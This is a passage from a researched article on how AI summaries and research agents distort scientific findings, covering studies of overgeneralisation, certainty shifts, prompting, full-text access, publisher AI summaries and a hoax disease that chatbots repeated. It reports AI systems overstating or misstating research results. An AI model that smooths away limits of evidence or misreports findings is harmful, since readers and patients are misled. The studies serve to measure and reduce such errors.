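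Sonnet may still have seen some text from the other 98%. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count full-page fetches but couldn't see how much text the model received from the search itself. Comparisons of how much the Claude and OpenAI models read are therefore unreliable. Google's system provided no data on its browsing.

Opening a cited page also doesn't guarantee that the model writing the report reads the full text. QUEST visited 74% of its cited pages on ResearcherBench, far more than any other system, but 55% of its claims there scored 3 or more. Opus 5.5 fetched fewer than 1% of its pages and had a slightly lower rate of smoothing. When QUEST visits a page, a second model reads it and returns only a short summary and the passages relevant to a stated goal. If that goal is to find support for an idea, the source's limitations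 may never reach the model that writes the report.

The number of pages a system opens doesn't predict how much it smooths its reports compared with other systems, but giving the same system access to the text seems to help. Luna and Sonnet smoothed their reports less when the researchers gave them the full documents, especially if the prompt also asked them to keep their conclusions within the evidence.

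## Do human writers do the same, and do readers notice?

Human writers also exaggerate research findings, and did so long before chatbots existed. In the two studies that compared AI summaries with human ones, the AI summaries changed the findings more often. But neither study fairly compares chatbots with the press releases and news stories that most people would otherwise read. The evidence on readers is also indirect, though it gives little reason to expect them to notice the errors.

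### Exaggeration without AI

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Petroc Sumner and his colleagues, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and the news stories that followed. Like Peters and Chin-Yee, they counted a text as exaggerated if it claimed more than the paper did.

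By that standard, 40% of the press releases exaggerated the advice to readers, 33% exaggerated causal claims, and 36% exaggerated how far animal research applies to people. The news stories mostly followed the press releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. This is only an association, and an exciting result might lead the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate independently. Still, it suggests that universities deserve some of the blame that usually goes to journalists.

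Two years later, the same group studied press releases from scientific journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. Exaggerated releases got no more coverage than the others. When the researchers combined both sets of releases, they found that those with caveats got no less coverage, and that stories were much more likely to include a caveat if the release had one. GPT-4.1 also seemed more likely to mention a study's limits when Isch and colleagues added a sentence about them to the abstract.

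Scientists also overgeneralise in their own papers. Peters and colleagues cite several analyses in which researchers used generics to describe findings from small, unrepresentative samples. In one of these, *Generic language in scientific communication* (2019), DeJesus and colleagues examined the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles. They found at least one generic in 89% of the articles, and authors with small samples used generics as often as authors with large ones. Generics were also more common in the highlights than in the longer abstracts. So people, too, leave out the limits of a finding when they have less space, and a one-sentence chatbot summary has very little space for them.

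People and models may make different errors. Press officers often strengthened advice, whereas the four older models for which Peters and Chin-Yee counted recommendations rarely added any and more often removed them. Models may overstate causation more than press officers do, since GPT-4.1 turned associations into causes in about nine in ten summaries of the rewritten abstracts. The studies used different definitions and papers, so their rates can't be compared directly, but whether people or models exaggerate more may depend on the type of claim.

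### Chatbots and medical experts

Peters and Chin-Yee made the more direct of the two comparisons, between AI summaries of 100 clinical articles and summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

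The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is again a ratio of odds. For example, if 40 of the 100 expert summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, about 76 of every 100 AI summaries would have contained one, or about twice as many.

The overall figure also hides a wide range. Converting the coefficients in the paper's regression table gives a separate ratio for each set of AI summaries:

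| AI summaries | Odds of a generalised conclusion, relative to the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT-4, first run | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT-4, second run | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-4, third run | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 |
| DeepSeek | 29 |

The last two numbers are very imprecise. DeepSeek's true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 99. Four of the six sets came from versions of GPT-4, so the overall figure mostly describes a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. None came from the Claude models, which had broadened abstracts less than most of the others. A different choice of models could have produced a much smaller gap or a larger one.

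The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they stated the findings. The experts may still have broadened some findings, because the data are compatible with odds of a broad claim up to 2.4 times as high as in the articles, but they clearly did so less than the chatbots. Verb tense may again explain part of the difference. If the experts habitually wrote in the past tense, they would have scored well even when they left out a dose or an age limit.

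The larger problem is that the human summaries come from medical experts, who know the field and write for colleagues who will notice if they get a trial wrong. They are probably close to the best human summarisers, so a chatbot could do much worse than they do and still be more faithful than a university press office. This is the right comparison for a doctor who used to read *Journal Watch* and now asks ChatGPT-4o, but not for a patient whose alternative is a headline.

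### Chatbots and journalists

Belem and colleagues' study is closer to the patient's situation. They took findings from a dataset that pairs sentences from papers with sentences from news coverage, so they could also compare the models with human writers. The human news texts shifted the certainty of the finding in 23.9% of cases. Five models rewriting findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist did so in 44% to 75% of cases. The lowest rate, from gpt-5.4-nano, was still nearly twice the human rate.

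Belem and colleagues do not call this a controlled comparison, and the models and journalists had different tasks. Each model received one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. The journalists probably never tried to rewrite that sentence. They may have worked from the whole paper, the press release or an interview with the scientist, and someone later matched a line in their story to a line in the paper. If the matching favoured news sentences that stayed close to the original, it would have left out some of the worst human distortions and made the journalists seem more accurate than they were.

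Changes in certainty are also harder to measure in a reporter's account than in a direct rewrite. The researchers validated their LLM judge for pairs of texts that make the same underlying claim, and they warn that other uses would need separate validation. A rewritten sentence will usually meet that condition, but a reporter's sentence about the same study may add a detail or combine two results, which makes it hard to tell whether the certainty changed or the claim did.

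According to the same paper, earlier work, including Sumner's, found that about 30% of findings were inflated as they passed through the media. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 75%, because the AI rates include sentences that became less certain. About half of gpt-5.4-nano's changes to scientific findings made them less certain, so perhaps only a fifth of its news-style sentences gained certainty. That would be below the human figure, although some of the earlier work measured exaggerated advice and causal claims rather than certainty.

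### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give a press officer, a reporter and a chatbot the same papers and the same brief, such as 150 words for readers with no medical training. Coders who didn't know who wrote each version would compare it with the paper. They would need to record claims that were narrowed as well as those that were broadened, and to count an omitted dose or null result separately from a change of tense. Otherwise the result would depend on whose house style fit the coding scheme.

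Equal conditions are not entirely realistic, because a reporter can phone the lead investigator and a chatbot can search the web. So it would also help to compare what people actually read. Researchers could take questions that patients ask and compare the chatbot's answer with the first news story or press release a patient would find by searching. The access view depends heavily on this second comparison, which neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Belem and colleagues attempted.

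Sumner's collection would be an easy place to start because his group has already coded the press releases. People certainly wrote them, since they date from 2011. Current models could summarise the same papers for the same kind of audience. However, a model may have seen those papers, and the news stories about them, during training. Researchers could avoid this by using new papers, but some of the press officers writing about those would probably use AI.

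### How readers interpret a broad claim

The survey by Peters and colleagues suggested that laypeople are less likely than scientists to mentally add the limits that a generic statement leaves out. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and showed them 18 conclusions from recent papers in psychology and medicine. Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a hedged version that used "might" or "the study suggests". Each participant saw only one version of each conclusion, so nobody could compare the wordings directly.

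On the five-point scale for how widely a finding applies, psychologists rated generics about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.5 points lower. These gaps are modest, but the "laypeople" were anyone with no more than an undergraduate degree, and many had studied science. The gap between a medical researcher and someone who left school at 16 could well be larger.

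The wording had little effect on how believable people found the claims. Past-tense versions scored 0.05 points higher for credibility than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.14 points lower. The past tense therefore doesn't appear to reduce trust, while a hedge may reduce it slightly. Many of the participants' comments were hostile to "might". One person complained that such a conclusion "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

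A second chatbot would be a weak check on whether a broad claim is credible. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them about 0.7 points higher than laypeople.

A high rating for breadth is a little ambiguous, because someone might recognise that "statins reduce the risk" is a broad statement without believing it holds for everyone. Peters and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, since the wording affected breadth and credibility differently, but they would like later studies to ask separately how broad a statement is and whether readers believe it. Participants also didn't see the original papers, so the survey shows how people read a broad sentence, but not whether they would notice that a summary had broadened it.

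### Can readers tell who wrote a summary?

Expert readers can't reliably tell an AI-written abstract from a human one. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. They chose 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and prepared three versions of each abstract: the original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that the same model wrote from the rest of the paper.

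About half of the participants had to guess which version they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They recognized fully AI-written abstracts in only three of 33 cases, and in 20 they thought a person had written the abstract without help. One participant credited an AI-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". Others took missing results or clumsy phrasing in human-written abstracts as signs of AI.

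Participants who were told who had written each version chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time. Among those who had to guess, no version was significantly more popular than the others. The appeal of the AI-edited abstracts therefore seems to have depended on their being labeled. The paper's own abstract leaves out this condition and says that AI-edited abstracts "are rated more favorably", which is an example of scientists broadening their own findings.

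Disclosure also seemed to raise trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who knew the authorship gave average trust scores of 0.78 to human abstracts, 0.83 to AI-edited ones and 0.54 to AI-written ones. The scores from people who were guessing were not clearly different from neutral. By contrast, most of the earlier research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that people trust a text less once they learn that AI was involved. The participants in Akpinar and colleagues' own study all used LLMs and may have been comfortable with them.

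Participants could not check any version against the full paper, so the study doesn't show whether the AI versions were faithful or whether anyone would have spotted a distortion. It does show that even specialists often don't know when they are reading an AI summary, so readers would struggle to take extra care with such summaries. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and writing from the best models of late 2026 is probably harder to recognise.

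### Memory and judgement

People who know the original can still end up remembering the summary instead. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested this with eyewitness memory rather than science. Participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later read an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary of it, and then took a memory test. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% got a key detail right, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

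A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), adds that the 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after watching the video. Telling them AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their familiarity with AI or trust in it. In a separate part of the project, the researchers asked chatbots to summarise videos. According to the same report, 95% of those summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

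This probably doesn't apply directly to research summaries, because most people who ask a chatbot about a paper haven't read it and so have no memory of it to distort. The closest parallel is a doctor who read a trial last year and uses an AI summary to refresh her memory before seeing a patient. If the summary leaves out the trial's age limit, she might forget there was one.

Memory of written material may also be less vulnerable to distortion than memory of a video. PsyPost reported on an experiment in which 180 people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Misleading summaries produced slightly more false memories than honest ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Discussing the article with a misleading chatbot was more of a problem, which is a concern if people ask follow-up questions about a summary. The results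 could differ from those of the video experiment because of the material, the delay or the kind of false detail. Finding out would require a test with actual research papers.

Warning people to look for errors may help only partly. In *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), errors in an AI-written police report distorted people's memory of the incident, and the two safeguards the researchers tried gave partial protection.

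For readers who never see the original, the more relevant question is how a summary affects their opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results, some with an AI summary that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a topic, and found that the summaries influenced what people thought. The effect can be large in shopping, where the stakes are lower. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that 83.7% of participants would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52.3% after reading the original reviews.

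People may not realise that AI summaries are influencing them. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alongside user reviews, participants said they trusted the reviews more. But the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it so, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. A label telling participants to be sceptical might not have helped much, because they already were.

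## Do newer models, better prompts and fuller reading help?

Newer models have not reliably fixed these distortions, and one obvious instruction seems to have made them worse. The largest improvement came from giving AI research agents the full text of their sources and specific rules for stating conclusions. This more than halved the share of claims that needed a material change, but few people use a chatbot this way.

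### Newer and larger models

In March 2025, newer models tended to do worse than older ones. In the test by Peters and Chin-Yee, LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o broadened medical findings more often than LLaMA 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, although ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as another exception, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalised summaries as Claude 2.

Not all of these comparisons isolate the effect of using a newer model. The figures for the older models come from a programming interface with the temperature set to 0.7, whereas most of the newer models ran on chat websites, where the company chooses the temperature. Only the two LLaMA models had the same set-up, and they show the largest rise.

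Belem and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same company. The table shows how often each model changed the certainty of a sentence.

| Model | News style: changed | News style: raised | News style: lowered | Radiology paraphrase: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| gpt-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
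| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% | 18.6% |

The larger Claude models did better on news rewriting, almost entirely because they raised certainty less often. The full-size gpt-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the smallest version but, unlike the smallest version, lowered it twice as often as it raised it. This is an improvement if the models are judged on bias, but the rewrites were no more faithful. The larger Gemini model lowered certainty less often but raised it slightly more often.

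The Claude and Gemini models differ in version as well as size, so their improvement could be due to newer training. The three GPT models share a version number and show no overall gain from size on news rewriting. In radiology, the largest Claude model did hardly better than the smallest. The best-performing GPT model, gpt-5.4-mini, was also the judge, but an older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, so bias towards its own output probably doesn't explain the result.

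Broader tests have had mixed results. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with ones by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, across five collections of texts. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale. They rated GPT's and Claude's summaries as more coherent than the human ones, which may be why earlier studies that asked only for an overall preference often favoured the models.

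Science news was a partial exception. The human summaries scored below the models' average when automated checks compared claims only with the source. Their scores recovered once the checks accepted outside knowledge, because the human writers had added background that wasn't in the paper.

Larger models seem less prone to outright misreading. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on 75 questions about papers that link microbes to cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced two and GPT-5 Nano produced seven. The smaller models misunderstood specialist methods, and GPT-5 Nano's mistakes also affected its judgement of how strong the evidence was. Zero errors in 75 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. In about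 nine answers out of ten, the two larger models also left out something the experts had included.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested the most recent models in any of these studies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, on research reports. The test included no older generation of models, so the rates of smoothing can't show a trend, but they do show that recent models still have the problem.

### Two opposite results on temperature

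Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting the temperature to 0 for high-stakes summaries. In their data, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. If half of a model's summaries were generalised at 0.7, about one in five would be at 0.

Belem and colleagues found the reverse for certainty. At temperature 0, their models' distortion of scientific sentences was 9% to 20% higher, mostly because the models raised certainty more often. The increase was largest for Llama 3.3. The higher distortion surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that lower temperatures reduced other kinds of distortion in tightly constrained tasks.

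Belem and colleagues used different models from Peters and Chin-Yee, and single sentences instead of abstracts. They compared temperature 0 with 1 instead of 0.7, and at 1 they limited sampling to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The two studies also measured different things. "Dulaglutide clearly lowered blood sugar in this trial" sounds more certain than the abstract, but it would pass Peters and Chin-Yee's test because it is in the past tense.

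Both results could occur because a model sticks to its most probable wording at temperature 0. Suppose a model writes "was" rather than "is" in 81% of its claims at temperature 0.7. In a summary with five claims, at least one "is" will appear about 65% of the time, which makes the summary count as generalised. At temperature 0, the model would write "was" every time. But if the same model drops "may" from 60% of hedged sentences at temperature 1, it could drop "may" from nearly all of them at temperature 0.

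This is only a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with LLaMA 3.3. That model generalised 89 of 100 abstracts at temperature 0.7, so its most likely wording was presumably the broad one, and temperature 0 should have made it generalise more often. Peters and Chin-Yee collected only 400 summaries at temperature 0, fewer than a tenth of their abstract summaries, and their tables don't give separate counts for them. Testing the same models on both measures at temperatures 0, 0.7 and 1 would settle the question fairly easily.

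For now, temperature 0 is a reasonable choice for preserving the scope of findings but a poor one for preserving hedges. Most users can't choose it, because many chat websites don't let them change the setting. Liu and colleagues tested temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 and found that human summaries were still more faithful than AI summaries at both.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tried two alternatives to a plain request for a summary. In one, they told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, an instruction that had improved accuracy on other tasks. In the other, they told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts received a generalised summary.

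| Model | Plain | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across the models, the step-by-step prompt made no significant difference, though it seems to have helped LLaMA 3.3 and hurt DeepSeek. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with this prompt. The paper's table shows a rise of 41 points for DeepSeek, although the paper describes the increase as up to 15 points in some models.

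Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with *ironic rebound*, in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of it more. They stress that this is untested and that models aren't people. A simpler possibility is that the request produced longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be written in the present tense.

The accuracy prompt appears to have backfired less for the two older GPT models when the results are broken down across all 200 abstracts. GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced a generic in 31 summaries with both the plain and the accuracy prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo's count fell from 51 to 47. With the accuracy prompt, both models also kept more of the generics that the scientists had written, which is more faithful. Summaries that switched from past to present tense did increase, from 23 to 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 41 to 47 for GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek's increase is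 too large to dismiss without a similar breakdown.

Belem and colleagues gave more specific instructions, adding three sentences to their prompts one at a time: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, the share of scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

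The first two sentences reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, so increases still outnumbered decreases. Only the third brought the two roughly into balance. In paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, about level with decreases. This removes the bias on average, but about 40% of individual rewrites still sounded either more or less certain than the source. The rule against copying phrases can't fully explain these remaining changes, because the news prompt had no such rule and left just as many.

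Liu and colleagues also tried writing more detailed prompts, asking models to reason before answering, and asking them to correct their own work. Human summaries were still more faithful in each case. Telling models which specific error to avoid has helped most. For example, Isch and colleagues asked their models to be cautious about causal claims, which worked well for most of them.

A prompt that names the error too narrowly can leave other distortions in place. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could silently add an instruction to report results in the past tense. This would improve scores on their test almost by definition. But if LLaMA had written that dulaglutide "was an effective and safe treatment option", the sentence would still have left out the dose and called the drug safe.

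### Giving the model the full text

A model can't report a study's limitations if the text available to it leaves them out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* points out that copyright and paywalls often keep AI systems from reading full papers, so a model may have only a study's abstract or a blog post about it. The paper recommends open licences that explicitly allow AI processing.

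Access alone isn't enough, though, since the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested on full articles still broadened the findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested access and instructions together. They took 61 questions on AI research and had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 write each report again under different conditions. In some, the agent received the full text of every document its first report had cited, with web search turned off. In some, it also received rules for matching conclusions to the evidence:

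- State the setting in which a result was shown, and don't generalise beyond it.
- Say so when sources disagree.
- Don't combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish.
- Avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it.
- If the sources don't support a conclusion, say so.

The table shows the share of main conclusions that still needed a material change.

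| What the agent had | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and rules | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and rules | 12% | 25% |

The combination improved results by 17 percentage points for Luna and 36 for Sonnet 5, compared with about 10 and 27 if the separate gains had simply added up. This makes sense because an agent that has seen only a search snippet can't follow a rule to state a study's conditions, and an agent with the whole paper may not mention them unless prompted to.

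Asked how hospitals could train a shared model, Luna recommended combining several safeguards, and its conclusion had a SmoothScore of 3 both with web search and with the full documents. Given the rules as well as the documents, it made the same recommendation but added that the documents didn't show this combination would eliminate the technical or legal risks, and its score fell to 1. But Luna's conclusion comparing two papers about reasoning models got worse, scoring 1 with the documents alone and 3 with the rules added.

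The rules closely match the errors that SmoothScore measures, so some improvement is to be expected. The agents don't seem to have raised their scores simply by saying less, since the reports written with documents and rules were 30% to 40% longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer main conclusions.

A separate test suggests that reading the documents also improves reports in other ways. The researchers had both agents revise their first drafts, then graded the results using marking schemes written by experts. With the full documents, Luna gained 4.1 points and Sonnet 5 gained 9.7, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised with no new material. Extracts of the evidence for and against each claim worked at least as well, with gains of 4.4 and 12.0, and were about a tenth to a fifth as long. So an agent may not need every page if a person or another model has already looked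 for the passages that count against its conclusion. This test measured the reports' overall quality, not how much they smoothed the evidence.

In the main experiment, the agents received only documents their own earlier reports had cited, so reading the full text couldn't correct a one-sided choice of sources.

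## How AI summaries are copied across the web

AI-written text now makes up a large share of the public web, and in a few well-documented cases, false statements about research have appeared on pages that people trust. Nobody has measured how often later writers copy a distorted AI summary. Experiments in which models repeatedly rewrite text suggest that errors can build up, at a rate that depends on the kind of text and the instructions the models receive.

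### Summaries on publishers' own pages

An error on a journal's own website is particularly bad because a careful reader would go there to check a claim.

In September 2024 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, published her first paper as lead author, on radioactive particles that British atomic tests had left around the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. The following March she found that the publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-generated questions and answers just below her abstract. According to Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025), the answers put the number of measurements behind the paper at three, when it was 51. Her team had split ten of its 11 seabed samples into 50 smaller batches and analysed the eleventh, from well south of the test sites, as a control. The AI had apparently confused her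 methods with those of an earlier study that she cited.

This error made the research look weaker than it was, unlike most of the errors in the tests of scope and certainty. Williams-Hoffman said that if a paper in her field had analysed only three samples, "I would toss it". Other researchers may have dismissed hers for the same reason, and she couldn't know, because nobody records the papers that people decide not to cite.

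Getting the number corrected took several weeks and many messages. Elsevier then deleted the whole section without telling Williams-Hoffman. A spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that the questions and answers came from a short test "with human oversight", and that Elsevier had clearly marked them as AI-generated and encouraged users to verify them through links to the sources. But Williams-Hoffman was the person most likely to spot the mistake, and Elsevier hadn't told her that the section existed. A colleague who studies bushfires reported similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his papers, but the journal's editorial department never replied.

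The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) went further in December 2025, when its digital library began showing AI summaries ahead of authors' abstracts. Readers had to select a separate tab to see the abstracts. Nelson, the library board member who called this a terrible idea, says nobody told the board about it in advance. He suspects it may have been an oversight by a staff member or an engineer. Soon after authors complained, the ACM made their abstracts the default again, but it kept the summaries, which now carry an AI label and the date they were generated.

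The ACM's library still has an AI summary one click away from the abstract. In *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, Heckel (2026) announced in March that his company was summarising the ACM's published papers. If one in a hundred of those 300,000 summaries contained a serious error, about 3,000 papers would be affected. Some authors will correct their summaries if the ACM lets them, but its flagship journal dates from 1954. Nelson points out that the library cannot reach many of the people who wrote its older papers, so neither an opt-in nor an opt-out system would work for them.

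The biology preprint server bioRxiv takes a less intrusive approach, letting readers of some papers request an AI summary and choose its reading level. Readers who request a summary are unlikely to mistake it for the authors' own words, but the summary still has to leave a lot out. For the protein paper that Nelson tried, the abstract had 219 words, the "Expert" summary 107 and the "General" one 88.

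None of these cases shows anyone copying a summary. Nobody has reported a blogger or another AI system repeating Elsevier's "three measurements". The cases do show how easily a publisher can put an unchecked summary next to the paper it describes.

### How much of the web is AI text

In October 2026, Visokay and colleagues published the best estimate of how much AI text is on the web. They used 71 snapshots of the web from January 2019 to August 2026, collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that stores copies of public pages. After excluding pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, they analysed a sample of 5.1 million pages.

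A simple random sample would have contained very few pages from the best-connected sites, so the researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank and sampled each tier separately. A site's PageRank depends on how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. The researchers then weighted the results to match the whole collection of pages.

To find the AI text, they ran detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of LLM writing. Open Pangram checked every page, while Binoculars checked only pages in English because it had caught just 15% of the AI texts in other languages.

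Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so the raw count needs correcting. In the simplest version of this correction, a detector flags a share *q* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of the human ones. The true share of AI pages is then

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 25% of pages, catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human pages. The true share of AI pages is then (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 23.5%. If the same detector flagged 5% of the pages in a 2019 snapshot, the true share would be zero.

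Visokay and colleagues used a more complex statistical model that let error rates differ by language, text length and type of site. They relied mainly on snapshots taken before 2022, when very few pages can have contained AI text, to estimate false alarms, and on texts of known origin to estimate missed cases.

Researchers estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

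AI text was much more common on the least connected sites (27.5% of pages) than on the most central ones (11.6%). The least connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, while the most central include those of the Internet Archive, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. Differences in language, text length and type of web address explain hardly any of the gap, which was 26.7% to 11.1% after the researchers adjusted for them.

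The two least connected tiers contain about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021, so their share of the growth is only somewhat larger than their share of the pages.

These are counts of AI text, most of which has nothing to do with science. They include, for example, a hair salon's page that the owner had a chatbot rewrite. They also include accurate AI summaries of trials along with misleading ones, and they miss pages where a person repeats a chatbot's mistake in her own words. To estimate how much distorted science is on the web, researchers would need three numbers that no one has published: how many pages report research findings, how many of those reports came from AI summaries, and how many of the summaries changed the finding.

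Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. It detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets, which are probably also the least likely to have a science reporter who would notice an error. The audit covered news of every kind, not only science.

Visokay and colleagues also cite a finding by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that seems to contradict theirs: the AI share of newly published articles in English rose sharply at first, then stayed about the same from early 2025 to early 2026. The two findings can both be true, because Visokay and colleagues counted all online pages, not just new ones. If half of new pages contain AI text and only a tenth of old ones do, the overall share will keep rising for years even if the share among new pages stays the same. But that rise should slow as the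 overall share approaches a half, and instead it sped up. The acceleration may therefore come from pages that Graphite didn't count, such as business pages or pages in other languages, or from old pages that their owners have rewritten with AI.

### An invented disease

A hoax offers a rare chance to trace one false medical claim through preprints, chatbots and a journal, because its inventor knew exactly where the claim started.

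Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information from the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She made up a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts about it and two preprints. The listed lead author was the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, of a university that doesn't exist. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* translates his name as "lying loser".

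The team posted the first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), on 26 April. Its results section describes a program that recognised the condition with 92% accuracy, and calls this an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The paper credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation", for its work in "advanced trickery". None of this appears in the abstract, which describes a rare disorder that affects about one person in 90,000.

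The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May. It reports a randomised trial in "made-up individuals", but those words appear only in the body of the paper. According to the abstract, the findings suggest a "causative role" for blue light.

A specialist could have spotted the hoax from the abstracts alone. Both give the wavelength of the blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The abstract of the supposed trial also mentions Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. Anyone without that knowledge would have had to read past the abstracts to learn that the disease was fictional.

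Chatbots soon repeated the claim. According to Smithsonian magazine, *Nature* reported in April 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot had called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in 2024. Google's Gemini had blamed it on too much blue light, and ChatGPT had told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named bixonimania, and others to questions about blue light and eyelid colour.

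When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms of bixonimania, such as pink eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, she said in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

She had planned the hoax around how companies gather training data from the web, but had doubted that the preprints would get into the models. Training probably doesn't explain the earliest answers. *Nature* dates them to April 2024, and the first preprint appeared four days before the end of that month, too late for any company to have trained and released a model on it by then. The chatbots more likely found the preprint, or the earlier blog posts, by searching the web.

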